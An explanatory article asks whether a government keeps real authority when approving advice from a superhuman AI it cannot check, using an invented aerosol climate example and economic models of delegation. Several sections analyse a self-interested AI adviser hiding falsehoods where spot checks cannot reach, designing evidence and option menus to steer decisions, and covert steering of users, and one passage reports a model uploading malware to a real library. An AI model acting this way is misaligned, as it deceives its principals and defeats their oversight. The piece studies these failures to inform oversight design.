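# Authority without verification: can people decide on advice from a superhuman AI system that they cannot check?

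## The problem of deciding on advice that cannot be checked

Authority without verification is the position of a person or institution that keeps the right to decide a matter but cannot check whether the advice behind the decision is true. People have long made decisions this way. Patients consent to surgery on a surgeon's word, and judges with no scientific training rule on the evidence of chemists. These arrangements are tolerable largely because other surgeons and chemists can examine the same facts and object. An AI system that knew more about a field than every human expert in it would remove that protection, since no human could give a competent second opinion. How much of the decision would still be human is a question for AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and for AI governance, which studies the rules and institutions around them.

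### A government and three climate programmes

The following example is invented. A government must adopt one of three climate programmes for the next fifty years:

- an emissions programme, which closes coal and gas plants quickly and accepts high energy prices for a decade or more;
- an adaptation programme, which cuts emissions slowly and spends the difference on sea walls, irrigation and new crops;
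- an aerosol programme, which relies on stratospheric aerosol injection: aircraft spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather, so that slightly less sunlight reaches the ground.

The government puts the question to an AI system that forecasts climates and economies far better than any human team. The system recommends the aerosol programme and supplies several thousand pages of analysis. The government's scientists can read the analysis but cannot follow the modelling, which tracks more interacting processes than any team could trace. Whenever they simplify the model enough to understand it, the ranking of the programmes changes.

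Aerosol injection makes the choice harder than most, for real physical reasons. A small release can show how the particles clump together and react with the air around them, but not how the monsoon responds to decades of dimmer sunlight. A trial large enough to show that would amount to the programme itself. Volcanic eruptions are a partial substitute. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991 and cooled the planet by roughly half a degree Celsius, but that was a single pulse, and it faded within a few years. Stopping the programme is also difficult. The particles fall out of the stratosphere in a year or two, so the aircraft have to keep flying. If they stop while carbon dioxide remains high, the masked warming returns quickly. The government therefore cannot try the programme, look at the result and easily reverse its decision.

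### Formal and real authority

In this example the government is the principal, the person or body that an AI system acts for and that holds formal authority, the recognised right to decide. The AI system is the adviser, which supplies the options, the evidence and a recommendation, though a human can be an adviser too. The government may or may not also have real authority, which is effective control over the choice. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a well-known model of the difference between formal and real authority.

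*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares human approval of AI output to government in Ming China, where the right to decide became separate from the work of reading documents and drafting replies. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380 to gather all executive power in the throne. One ruler could not read all the documents that arrived from the provinces, so a Grand Secretariat developed to read them. Its secretaries attached a slip of paper with a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor, using a vermilion brush, could approve a draft or write a new one.

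The parallel is imperfect because the government in the example lacks the ability to redo the modelling, however much time it has. An emperor was short only of time, and if he distrusted a draft, he could set aside an afternoon to read the original document and write his own reply.

Reading the original would have been a step towards verification, which means establishing that a claim is true without relying on the word of whoever makes it. Without verification, approval may become ratification, which is approval that the principal would have given whether or not the advice was sound. Suppose the adviser's rainfall forecasts contain a serious error, but its thousands of pages look just as convincing as they would without it. If the cabinet would sign with or without the error, it is ratifying the advice, even if the advice happens to be excellent.

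*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes a framework for research teams that include AI systems, and it sets a demanding standard for substantive approval. The person who authorises a recommendation must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override or escalate the recommendation. The government has the formal power to override its adviser and can request further checks, but only the adviser is competent to run them. It can read the evidence but cannot assess it.

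Workplace rules also shift authority. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts a workplace where a manager decides whether to adopt a machine's recommendations with one where the same recommendations become default assignments that employees must justify overriding. In the climate decision, a law requiring ministers to explain in writing any departure from the adviser's ranking would shift authority in the same way, even though the same ministers would still sign the decision.

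### Finding an answer and checking it

Checking an answer often takes far less skill than finding it, and much of the hope for human control over more capable systems rests on this. For example, suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. Trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions to find the answer, 83 times 97, but confirming it takes one multiplication. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly NP, and most of them believe that some problems in this class cannot be solved quickly. If climate advice were like this, a government could be far less capable than its adviser and still catch the adviser's mistakes.

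The multiplication works as a check because everyone agrees beforehand what a right answer is, and because the check is finished before anyone acts on the result. Computers can also check formal proofs line by line, but outside mathematics those two conditions hold less often. According to *The Chancellor Trap*, verifying an AI-written legal brief or medical diagnosis requires a human to repeat the mental work the machine has already done. This is too strong as a general claim, since a clerk can confirm in a minute that a cited judgment exists and contains the quoted words. It is closer to the truth for the argument's overall soundness, because the clerk then has to look for what the brief leaves out, such as an inconvenient line of cases. A climate recommendation depends heavily on overall soundness, and in the example nobody can repeat the work.

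The advice is also hard to check because the aerosol programme would affect harvests over decades. Observation could settle whether the forecast was right only long after the government had acted on it, and a government that waits for the evidence is choosing to go without the programme in the meantime.

The government also makes this decision only once. Anyone can test a weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain by counting how often it rained on such days, but fifty years of one climate programme produce only one outcome. The government never sees what the other two programmes would have done. If the monsoon failed in year twelve, the government's scientists would still have to work out whether the particles had caused the failure.

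Even if every minister accepted the forecast in full, they would still have to make a value judgement. Suppose it showed fewer deaths from heat worldwide but a drier climate for one farming region of ten million people. Someone would have to weigh the lives against the farms, and measurement cannot settle that choice. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, makes a similar distinction about the behaviour of its own models. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) grants that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in domains with objective criteria of success, such as mathematics, but says of ethical questions that "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". An adviser that ranks the programmes has made those tradeoffs somewhere in its modelling, and a minister who cannot follow the modelling may not find out where.

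### What the companies' rankings settle

Leading AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and two of the best known rank the people whose instructions a model should follow. Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). *Claude's Constitution* uses "principals" for those "whose instructions Claude should give weight to" and on whose behalf it should act. Anthropic normally gets the most trust, followed by operators (companies and individuals who build on Anthropic's models) and then users, but "This is not a strict hierarchy". Users have some entitlements that operators cannot override, and Claude may refuse a request that seems unethical even if it comes from Anthropic. Where principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's legitimate decision-making processes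 "get the final say".

OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. In the wording of October 2025, in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the levels of authority are:

1. Root: rules that no developer, user or system message can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary through messages of its own.
3. Developer: instructions from those who build applications on the models.
4. User: instructions from the people who use them.
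5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override.

Below these comes a category with the title "No Authority", which holds quoted text, the output of tools and the model's own messages.

OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently on 29 October 2026. It writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models should use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". OpenAI still writes the rules and sets the boundaries. Developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the new one "philosophically and practically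 similar" to the old.

In these rankings, a government using either company's model would be an operator or developer, or a user, and would rank below the company that trained the model. Anthropic states explicitly that rank depends on a participant's role in the conversation, whatever kind of entity it is. Subject to the company's higher rank, the cabinet has formal authority over the model. It gives the instructions, and the model's replies cannot bind it. But if the cabinet asks the model to recommend a programme, the model fully complies by recommending one. If the ministers then sign because they have nothing else to go on, a message from the bottom of the chain of command has determined national policy without anyone disobeying an instruction.

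Both companies touch on this. Anthropic accepts that people may depend on a source they cannot easily verify, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if their trust is "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted". OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec adds guidance on supporting human oversight, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of its examples. A model that compares job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. That practice would help the cabinet with the weighing of lives against farms, at least if there were few weights, but it would do little to help with the rainfall forecasts.

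The documents also describe intended behaviour, which the models do not always achieve. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience in September 2026 that he would not claim Claude follows the constitution 100 per cent of the time. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

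This problem can arise before any AI system outclasses every climate scientist. Anthropic describes its project as the creation of entities "whose capabilities may come to rival or exceed our own". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) reports that the company is already considering a requirement of human review for certain decisions, which it has not yet named, as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) take on more of its research. The paper expresses doubt that a human signature will be enough, because people tend to approve the options and recommendations that agents give them. It cites a recent trial in which participants chose, 86 per cent of the time, the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. That figure alone does not measure the agents' influence, because some participants may have chosen the same option anyway.

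### An adviser with its own aims, and an honest one

The agents in that trial had a hidden assignment. An adviser can also be candid but give reasoning that people cannot follow, and that problem calls for different precautions.

A self-interested adviser is one whose recommendations are systematically biased towards some end other than the principal's. That end may come from an accident of training, an instruction from the developer, or tampering, and it need not resemble a human motive. In the climate example, such an adviser might favour the aerosol programme because the programme needs constant expert management, which would keep the adviser in use for fifty years.

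An honest adviser that reports what its modelling supports, including its doubts, can still be badly wrong, and no person can follow its reasoning. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that dangerous behaviour requires no malevolence. The causes they list include poorly specified objectives and unexpected generalisation, in which a learned habit carries over into circumstances where it does not fit. A false belief can also be enough to cause such behaviour. Harvard Gazette reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library to complete a task. Anthropic writes that people cannot yet verify "whether the values and capabilities of an AI meet the bar" for trusting its judgement.

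What a spot check can show depends on whether the adviser is honest or self-interested. Suppose that a recommendation rests on 100 factual claims, that five of them are false, and that the government can verify 20. If an honest adviser's errors are equally likely to fall anywhere, the 20 verified claims contain one false claim on average, and the chance that they contain none is about 32 per cent. A clean check is then mild evidence that the rest is in order. A self-interested adviser that can predict which claims the government is able to verify will place all five falsehoods among the other 80. The check will then always come out clean, and the government will learn nothing about the claims it could not verify. Even an honest adviser's errors may cluster among those 80 claims, because its trainers could correct it only where they could check it.

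A cabinet can also ask an honest adviser which single assumption, if false, would most change the ranking, and then assign its few scientists to check that assumption. If the adviser is self-interested, the answer is one more piece of advice that the cabinet cannot check. The cabinet cannot tell from the recommendation itself which kind of adviser it has.

### Proposed remedies

Several proposals aim to restore some of the principal's judgement without making it as capable as its adviser. Most come from research on scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Decomposition splits a claim into sub-claims that together settle it and are each easier to judge, so the cabinet would rule on many small questions about rainfall, costs and harvests. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge, in the hope that each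 will expose the other's errors. Rival advisers are separately built systems that each make their own recommendation to the same principal. If they disagree, the government knows that at least one is wrong.

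## How an adviser can control a choice it does not formally make

A principal can keep the right to make a decision and still lose control of it before making it. The principal may stop checking the advice because the adviser knows so much more. The adviser may report the facts in a way that favours one outcome, or draw up the list of options so that the principal picks the one the adviser prefers. Economists modelled these situations between 1978 and 2011 with human advisers in mind, such as division managers and lobbyists. The models depend mainly on who knows what and who gains from which outcome, so they carry over to AI systems fairly well. An AI system's equivalent of the adviser's preferred option is the one its training leads it to recommend.

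### Checking falls as the adviser improves

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes an organisation that can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first nobody knows what the projects are worth. The principal finds out with probability E and the adviser with probability e, and each can raise its chance through more effort. The best project is worth B to the principal. The adviser's favourite is worth aB to the principal on average, where a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. In the simplest case, a is the probability that both favour the same project.

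If the principal finds out, it picks its own best project and can ignore the adviser. If only the adviser finds out, it proposes its favourite and the principal approves. If neither does, the organisation does nothing. The principal can therefore expect EB + (1 − E)eaB, less the cost of its own checking.

An uninformed principal can overrule the adviser but has no reason to, because its alternatives are worse than approving the proposal. Picking a project blindly is too risky, since at least one would be a disaster. Doing nothing is worth zero, while the adviser's favourite is worth aB on average. A blind pick would also hurt the adviser, so an adviser that has learned nothing does better to admit it. The principal can therefore take any proposal as a sign that the adviser knows the facts.

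Successful checking is worth B to the principal, but with probability e the principal would have received aB anyway by approving the proposal. The marginal gain from checking is therefore (1 − ae)B, and the principal raises E, the probability that checking succeeds, until the marginal cost equals that gain. If B is 1 and checking costs E²/2, the marginal cost is E, so the principal chooses E = 1 − ae. The adviser in effect decides whenever it knows the facts and the principal does not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

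| Adviser's knowledge (e) | Agreement (a) | Principal's checking (E) | Chance that the adviser in effect decides | Principal's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.145 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With agreement at 0.9, raising the adviser's knowledge from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the principal's checking from 0.55 to 0.145 and raises the chance that the adviser in effect decides from about 0.23 to 0.81. The principal's payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.87, so it is right to check less. Real people may also rely too much on advice because they are lazy or gullible, but checking would fall even if they were neither.

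The calculation requires the principal to know a. Suppose the cabinet believes that a is 0.9 when it is really 0.3. It will check with probability 0.145, and its payoff will be about 0.38. If it had known the true value, it would have checked with probability 0.715 and received about 0.54. A cabinet with no record of similar decisions has little evidence for estimating a.

Checking the climate adviser also takes far more work than these numbers assume. If it takes ten times as much, the principal in the second row checks with probability 0.0145, and the adviser in effect decides about 94 per cent of the time. No scientist in the government can follow the rainfall forecasts, so for those E is close to zero however much work the government puts in.

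Aghion and Tirole note an exception to automatic approval. If one of the projects that the adviser might propose would harm the principal, the principal can refuse to approve any proposal until the adviser shows that it is not the harmful one. This works only with hard information, which the other side can verify immediately and at no cost. The cabinet could demand hard information about the price of the aircraft. But the adviser's claim that the monsoon will hold is soft information, which nobody can confirm, so the cabinet gains nothing by demanding proof.

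They also ask when an adviser would help the principal to check, for instance by pointing out which few projects deserve attention. Suppose the principal's favourite project gives the adviser 90 per cent of what its own favourite would. An adviser that learns the facts half the time gains by helping, because a well-informed principal will often find a good project when the adviser has none to propose. An adviser that learns the facts 95 per cent of the time loses by helping, because it would nearly always have got its own way. In general, the adviser gains only if the share it gets from the principal's favourite exceeds its chance of learning the facts. A developer could train an adviser to explain itself regardless, but a self-interested adviser loses its reason to be clear as its knowledge becomes nearly complete.

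A principal might instead let the adviser proceed and step in later. Aghion and Tirole find that if reversing a decision causes losses, the principal will overrule only mistakes that would cause larger ones. Stopping the aerosol programme would bring back the warming it had masked, so the government would accept results well short of what it had hoped for before cancelling it.

### The same model with an AI system in it

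*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI system to this model on the principal's side. A human agent must work to learn the facts, while the organisation's AI system learns them with a fixed probability at no further cost. The better the AI system, the less the human works, even when the human holds the final decision. With the paper's simplest cost function and interests that agree at 0.9, raising the AI system's chance of learning the facts from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the human's effort from 0.55 to 0.145.

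An organisation may therefore prefer a worse AI system. Suppose the cost function is the same, the AI system decides whenever it knows the facts, and the best project is worth 1. Without the AI system, the human always learns the facts and the organisation receives 0.90. With an AI system that learns the facts 44 per cent of the time, the organisation receives about 0.72. It does not reach 0.90 again until the AI system learns them 89 per cent of the time. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which the organisation biases towards options its staff dislike so that they work harder to keep it from deciding.

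These remedies work only if people can find the answer through their own effort. In the climate example they can't, and the best choice in the model is then to give the decision to the AI system outright. The model also rests on the assumption that the AI system, when it knows the facts, mostly picks what the organisation wants, and the cabinet has no way to confirm this.

A private AI adviser can also weaken oversight further up a chain of command. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) considers a chief executive who can ask the board of directors for help, but asking suggests weakness and raises the risk of dismissal. A private AI adviser lets the executive avoid asking. To get the executive to share information again, shareholders choose a friendlier board that monitors less. Giving the directors AI too reduces this effect, but reverses it only if AI helps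 them considerably more than it helps the executive. A prime minister with a private AI adviser might have similar reasons to tell parliament less.

*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) models a strategist whose announcements guide other people's choices. As the strategist becomes more credible, giving it formal control over those choices adds less, because people follow the announcements anyway. Gans presents this as a thought experiment with a deliberately simplified AI, but it suggests that a government can't protect its authority just by withholding formal powers from an adviser that everyone believes.

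### Reports that blur the facts

So far the adviser has affected the outcome only by knowing more and proposing what it prefers. It can also shape what the principal believes. Suppose the cabinet has accepted some aerosol injection and must choose its scale, from 0 for none to 1 for the largest fleet available. The right scale depends on facts that only the adviser knows, and the cabinet considers every value equally likely. The adviser always prefers a scale larger than the right one by a fixed amount b, its bias. The cabinet knows b but cannot verify anything the adviser says.

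The cabinet cannot rely on exact figures in this setting. If it took them at face value, an adviser with b = 0.1 that knew the right scale to be 0.5 would report 0.6. The cabinet would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would then add more, and soon the figure would carry no information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proves that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, the adviser in effect reports only which interval contains the truth, much as a letter grade gives only the range of an exam score.

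*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through the case b = 0.1. The most informative equilibrium has two grades, one running from 0 to 0.3 and the other from 0.3 to 1. The cabinet chooses the midpoint of the grade it receives, 0.15 or 0.65. The boundary falls at 0.3 because an adviser that knows the right scale is 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no reason to prefer either grade. It does better with the low grade when the right scale is below 0.3 and with the high grade when it is above.

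The same reasoning makes each grade wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N grades and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1, which limits N. At b = 0.01 the adviser can convey at most seven grades, and at b = 0.05 at most three, which run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. Once b reaches 0.25 there is only one grade, so the report conveys nothing. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, there are also equilibria with fewer grades, down to one with a single grade, in which the cabinet ignores the adviser.

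An adviser whose ideal differs from the cabinet's by a twentieth of the whole scale can therefore tell it little more than "small", "medium" or "large". Several thousand pages of analysis would not help if the cabinet could not verify the figures, because the adviser could just as easily have written different ones. The limit can shift a little. Blume and colleagues show that if a small share of messages arrives garbled, the adviser can sometimes convey more grades and both sides end up better off. Adding a rival adviser can also change the limit.

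A cabinet that trusts the adviser too much may believe that b is zero when it is 0.1. It will then accept the reported 0.6 as the right scale, and the adviser will get exactly what it wanted.

### Choosing which evidence exists

In the climate example, the adviser decides which simulations to run, which trials to fund and which past events to compare them with, because nobody else is competent to. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) builds on a 2011 model by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In that model, the adviser designs a test before anyone knows the result. The principal knows exactly how the test works, and the adviser cannot hide or alter the outcome.

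Suppose the cabinet thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the aerosol programme is safe for the monsoon, and will approve it only if that chance reaches 50 per cent. Without further evidence, the cabinet rejects the programme. With a perfect test, it would approve 30 per cent of the time. The adviser instead designs a test that a safe programme always passes and a harmful one passes three times in seven. In 100 such cases, all 30 safe programmes pass, and so do 30 of the 70 harmful ones. A programme that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, which is just enough for approval. The cabinet approves 60 programmes, half of them harmful.

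The cabinet reasons correctly here and the adviser does not lie. Yet the cabinet does no better than it would with no test, because at a 50 per cent threshold the harmful approvals cancel out the good ones. The adviser, which wanted approval, gets all the benefit of the test.

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo could serve as such a test. A climate model that correctly reproduces the cooling after 1991 has passed a real check, but a model that is wrong about the effects of decades of dimmer sunlight might pass too, because the eruption dimmed sunlight only briefly. Even if the adviser reported the match accurately, the cabinet would need to know how often a bad model passes to judge how strong the evidence is. The cabinet knows that rate in the Kamenica and Gentzkow model, but here the government's scientists would probably have to ask the adviser for it.

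### Choosing the options

In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model in which a proposer makes a single offer that the other side can accept or refuse. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) gives everyday examples, such as an estate agent who recommends a house or a search committee that puts forward one candidate. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, 0 now stands for no change from current policy. Suppose the cabinet's ideal choice is 0.4, perhaps a small aerosol programme that ends after twenty years alongside fast cuts in emissions, and the adviser's ideal choice is 1.

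The cabinet's ideal is 0.4, and it accepts any offer at least as close to that as no change is. No change is 0.4 away, so it accepts anything up to 0.8. The adviser offers 0.8. The cabinet has a veto, uses it rationally and knows what it wants, but still gains nothing, because 0.8 is exactly as bad for it as no change.

The adviser's power grows as the status quo gets worse. If warming continues and the no-change position moves from 0 to −0.2, that position is 0.6 from the cabinet's ideal. The cabinet will then accept anything up to 1, and the adviser gets exactly the policy it wants. Delay therefore helps the adviser in the climate case, whether or not the adviser caused it.

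Kim and colleagues show that a cabinet unsure of its own ideal accepts offers up to twice its expected ideal, provided that its losses grow with the square of the distance from its ideal. They also let the proposer design the evidence. Suppose the cabinet's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, where a negative value means that it would rather wind down aerosol research than expand it. Its expected ideal is 0, so it refuses every offer. The adviser then commissions a study that shows only whether the ideal lies above −1/3. Two times in three, the study shows that it does, so the expected ideal rises to 1/3 and the cabinet accepts an offer of 2/3. By controlling both the evidence and the offer, the adviser can get a programme through a cabinet that would otherwise have vetoed everything.

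A suspicious principal can instead refuse the proposal. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies a proposer that sees several workable policies and puts one to a responder. In the paper's example, a random policy is good for both sides about 86 per cent of the time. But the proposer picks its favourite, and the more policies it has to choose from, the worse that favourite tends to be for the responder. A responder that can never evaluate the proposal should approve it if the proposer had three or fewer policies to choose from and refuse it if the proposer had four or more.

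When the responder can understand the proposal one time in four, and eight policies are available, the proposer now offers something good for both sides in about 84 per cent of cases, because a bad offer might be caught. A responder that can't evaluate the offer still approves it only about 17 per cent of the time, and overall just 34 per cent of proposals pass. This mistrust protects the responder from bad proposals but also blocks most of the good ones. Both sides would do better if the proposer put forward a policy at random instead of choosing one.

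This conflicts with the automatic approval in Aghion and Tirole because they assume that the adviser's favourite option is still good for the principal on average, whereas in Ali and colleagues, selection from a long enough list makes it bad on average. A system that can search thousands of possible climate programmes has a very long list, so its skill at finding options becomes a reason to distrust the one it proposes. The cabinet would need to know how far the adviser's interests differ from its own to tell which model describes its position.

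Ali and colleagues find that offering several options can benefit both sides if the menu is broad compared with the number of workable policies, but that a narrow menu can make approval even less likely than a single proposal does. If the adviser drew up the three climate programmes after considering thousands, the menu is narrow, and ministers who compare the three carefully will still not discover the small, temporary aerosol programme they would have preferred.

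### What honesty and shared aims would remove

The adviser can do all of this without making a false statement. It can accurately describe every option it presents, accurately report the result of every test it runs and truthfully call the right scale "large". A rule against lying would therefore leave all of these forms of control in place. To weaken them, the adviser would have to volunteer the options it left out, the tests it chose not to run and the exact figure behind the grade, and the cabinet would have to be able to tell that it had done so.

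Shared aims remove more, because with b = 0 the adviser has no reason to distort its reports, and exact figures become believable. An adviser that wants what the cabinet wants would design the most informative test it could, and if it knew the cabinet's ideal to be 0.4, it would offer 0.4. It would still control the reports, evidence and menus, but would have no reason to use that control against the cabinet.

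Even when the principal's and adviser's interests agree completely, as in the last row of the table above, the principal checks with probability 0.05, and the adviser in effect decides 90 per cent of the time. This does the principal no harm in the model, because the adviser either learns the facts perfectly or knows that it has learned nothing. A real adviser can be confidently wrong. If the principal could notice such an error only by learning the facts for itself, it would notice about one error in twenty.

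The cabinet also has to know that the adviser shares its aims. Blume and colleagues describe a 2003 model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the receiver is unsure whether the sender is biased. In the equilibria Morgan and Stocken found, even a perfectly aligned sender can convey its exact information only in the lower part of the scale. In the climate example, the cabinet might take an unbiased adviser's recommendation of a small aerosol programme at face value but treat its recommendation of a large one as only a rough guide, because a biased adviser would recommend a large one too.

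### Aims that the developer sets

A government that buys an AI system cannot set all its aims. Park (2026), writing at the Bank for International Settlements, argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that companies fix part of a system's judgement when they train it for safety, honesty and other values, and that customers can change its recommendations only within the range that remains, which he calls the behavioural feasible set. He connects this to the models above, since whoever controls the options and the framing of trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal right to sign.

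Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the model must decide whether to halt production. In each dilemma, one option matched the values that AI developers usually train for, and the other served the firm's commercial interest. Park asked each question 50 times in neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures, such as a warning that the firm would go bankrupt within months. He counted a reversal when a model that favoured the safe option under neutral wording chose it less than half the time under pressure.

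Before it was trained to follow instructions and values, Meta's Llama 3.1 reversed in 20 of 30 eligible cases (66.7 per cent). After that training, it reversed in 5 of 57 (8.8 per cent). OpenAI's gpt-5-mini reversed in 15 of 60 cases (25.0 per cent) and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60 (1.7 per cent). Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty.

The gap between the two Llama versions probably overstates what the training removed. In the dilemmas where the untrained version favoured the safe option, it chose that option only 58 per cent of the time on average, compared with 92 per cent for the trained version, so a small push was enough to count as a reversal. Some of the rigidity is also desirable, since few regulators would want a system that keeps a food factory running because the owners are short of money. All of these models are small, and their makers have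 since released much stronger ones. The difference between the two commercial models matters most for the climate case, because a customer that changed supplier might not notice that it had also changed which recommendations it could get.

Park also asked the two Llama versions to rank five groups (shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability) in eight decisions, such as a round of cost cuts. The untrained version put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time and customers first 8 per cent, while the trained version put shareholders first 28 per cent of the time and customers first 42 per cent. The weights were about as far from equal as before, so training replaced one set of priorities with another. How a climate adviser weighs heat deaths against farms may likewise depend on how its developer trained it.

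Park recommends testing a system in this way before giving it a role in decisions, and again after every update. The cabinet could do this without following the climate modelling, by telling the adviser to count losses in the farming region double and seeing whether the ranking of the three programmes changes. If the ranking stayed the same, the cabinet would still have to work out whether the adviser had ignored the new weight or the aerosol programme came first under both weightings.

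## Whether approving unchecked advice counts as authority

A cabinet that signs the aerosol programme has used its formal authority, but people disagree about whether it has decided anything. Sceptics think the signature is a formality. Others think this is how government normally works, since ministers have always relied on experts they could not check. Some accept this argument for human experts but not for AI systems. Still others think that authority comes in degrees and that a signature can serve several purposes.

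### A yes that bad advice would also have won

The sceptics think ratification adds nothing to the advice, because the adviser alone determined whether the country got a good programme and the ministers only signed it.

Responsiveness measures how much a principal's approval depends on the quality of the advice. It is the share of sound recommendations that the principal approves minus the share of unsound ones. A recommendation is sound if it serves the principal's own ends at least as well as the alternatives, so advice based on an accurate forecast is still unsound if it weighs lives against farms wrongly. A principal that approves 95 per cent of sound recommendations and 94 per cent of unsound ones scores 0.01. If it approved only 35 per cent of the unsound ones, it would score 0.60. Pure ratification scores zero, as do refusing everything and tossing a coin, because none of these depends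 on the quality of the advice. The score can fall below zero if the adviser makes its unsound proposals more attractive than its sound ones.

The responsiveness score also indicates how useful the principal's review is. If 80 per cent of recommendations are sound, the principal will rule correctly more often than a machine that approves equally often but at random. The difference is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × the score, which gives about 3 extra correct rulings in every 1,000 at a score of 0.01 and 192 at 0.60. Outsiders should also give more weight to an approval from a principal with a higher score. A member of parliament who thought a recommendation 80 per cent likely to be sound should move to 80.2 per cent on learning that a principal with a score of 0.01 had approved it, and to about 92 per cent if the principal scored 0.60.

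A government could measure its responsiveness by asking outsiders to plant faulty recommendations among the real ones. A few dozen of each kind would distinguish a responsiveness of 0.60 from zero, but distinguishing 0.01 from zero would take roughly 4,000 of each. The cabinet makes its climate decision only once, so the score would have to come from rehearsals on other decisions. The outsiders would also understand the errors they planted, and such errors may be easier to notice than those of a system no human can follow.

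The best objection to this standard is that it condemns decisions that nobody regards as empty. Someone who buys aspirin would have swallowed a mislabelled tablet just as readily, yet still decided to take aspirin. The sceptic can reply that the buyer used judgement in choosing the source. The buyer would not have bought loose tablets from a stranger, and pharmacists and regulators keep most bad tablets off the shelves. Responsiveness then measures the choice of source, as the share of reliable sources accepted minus the share of unreliable ones accepted. This defends the aspirin buyer, but it defends the cabinet only if somebody had sorted reliable AI advisers from unreliable ones, which the cabinet can't do by looking at the recommendation.

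### Setting the ends and keeping the right to refuse

Those who think that approving unchecked advice is a real use of authority start from how much everyone takes on trust. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to believe that someone else has it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues got particular numbers in it. He concluded that insisting on thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational.

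People who rely on advice they cannot check still keep a good deal of control. A patient with a damaged hip chooses the goal of walking without pain, and she can refuse the operation or find another surgeon. Ministers and company directors depend on their engineers and accountants in much the same way. On this view, a cabinet advised by an AI system has real authority if it tells the system what to aim for and can refuse its recommendation, reverse the decision later or stop using the system.

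The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority holds that an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by acting on their own judgement. If the adviser forecasts better than anyone else, ministers who follow it serve their own ends better. But Raz's theory describes the party that gives the directives, so applying it here makes the adviser the authority and the ministers its subjects. It can show that deferring is sensible, but not that the ministers are governing. Raz also excluded matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and weighing heat deaths against farms may well be one of them.

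In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued against guardianship, or rule by those with superior knowledge. He accepted that citizens hand many decisions to experts, as patients do, provided they keep the final say. A patient can leave the doctor, but people under guardians have given up that power. Dahl also denied that expertise settles how much risk to accept. Suppose the adaptation programme is certain to save 1 million lives, while the aerosol programme has a 90 per cent chance of saving 1.5 million and a 10 per cent chance of causing 1 million deaths. The aerosol programme saves more lives on average, 1.25 million, but climate science cannot settle whether ministers should take the gamble.

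Much of this argument depends on whether a principal can set ends without understanding the means. Suppose the cabinet tells the adviser to minimise deaths from heat, flood and hunger over fifty years within a fixed budget, and the adviser ranks the aerosol programme first. Ministers may also care a great deal that their successors will have to keep the aircraft flying, but the instruction leaves this out. They might never have thought of it as a separate end if nobody had described the means.

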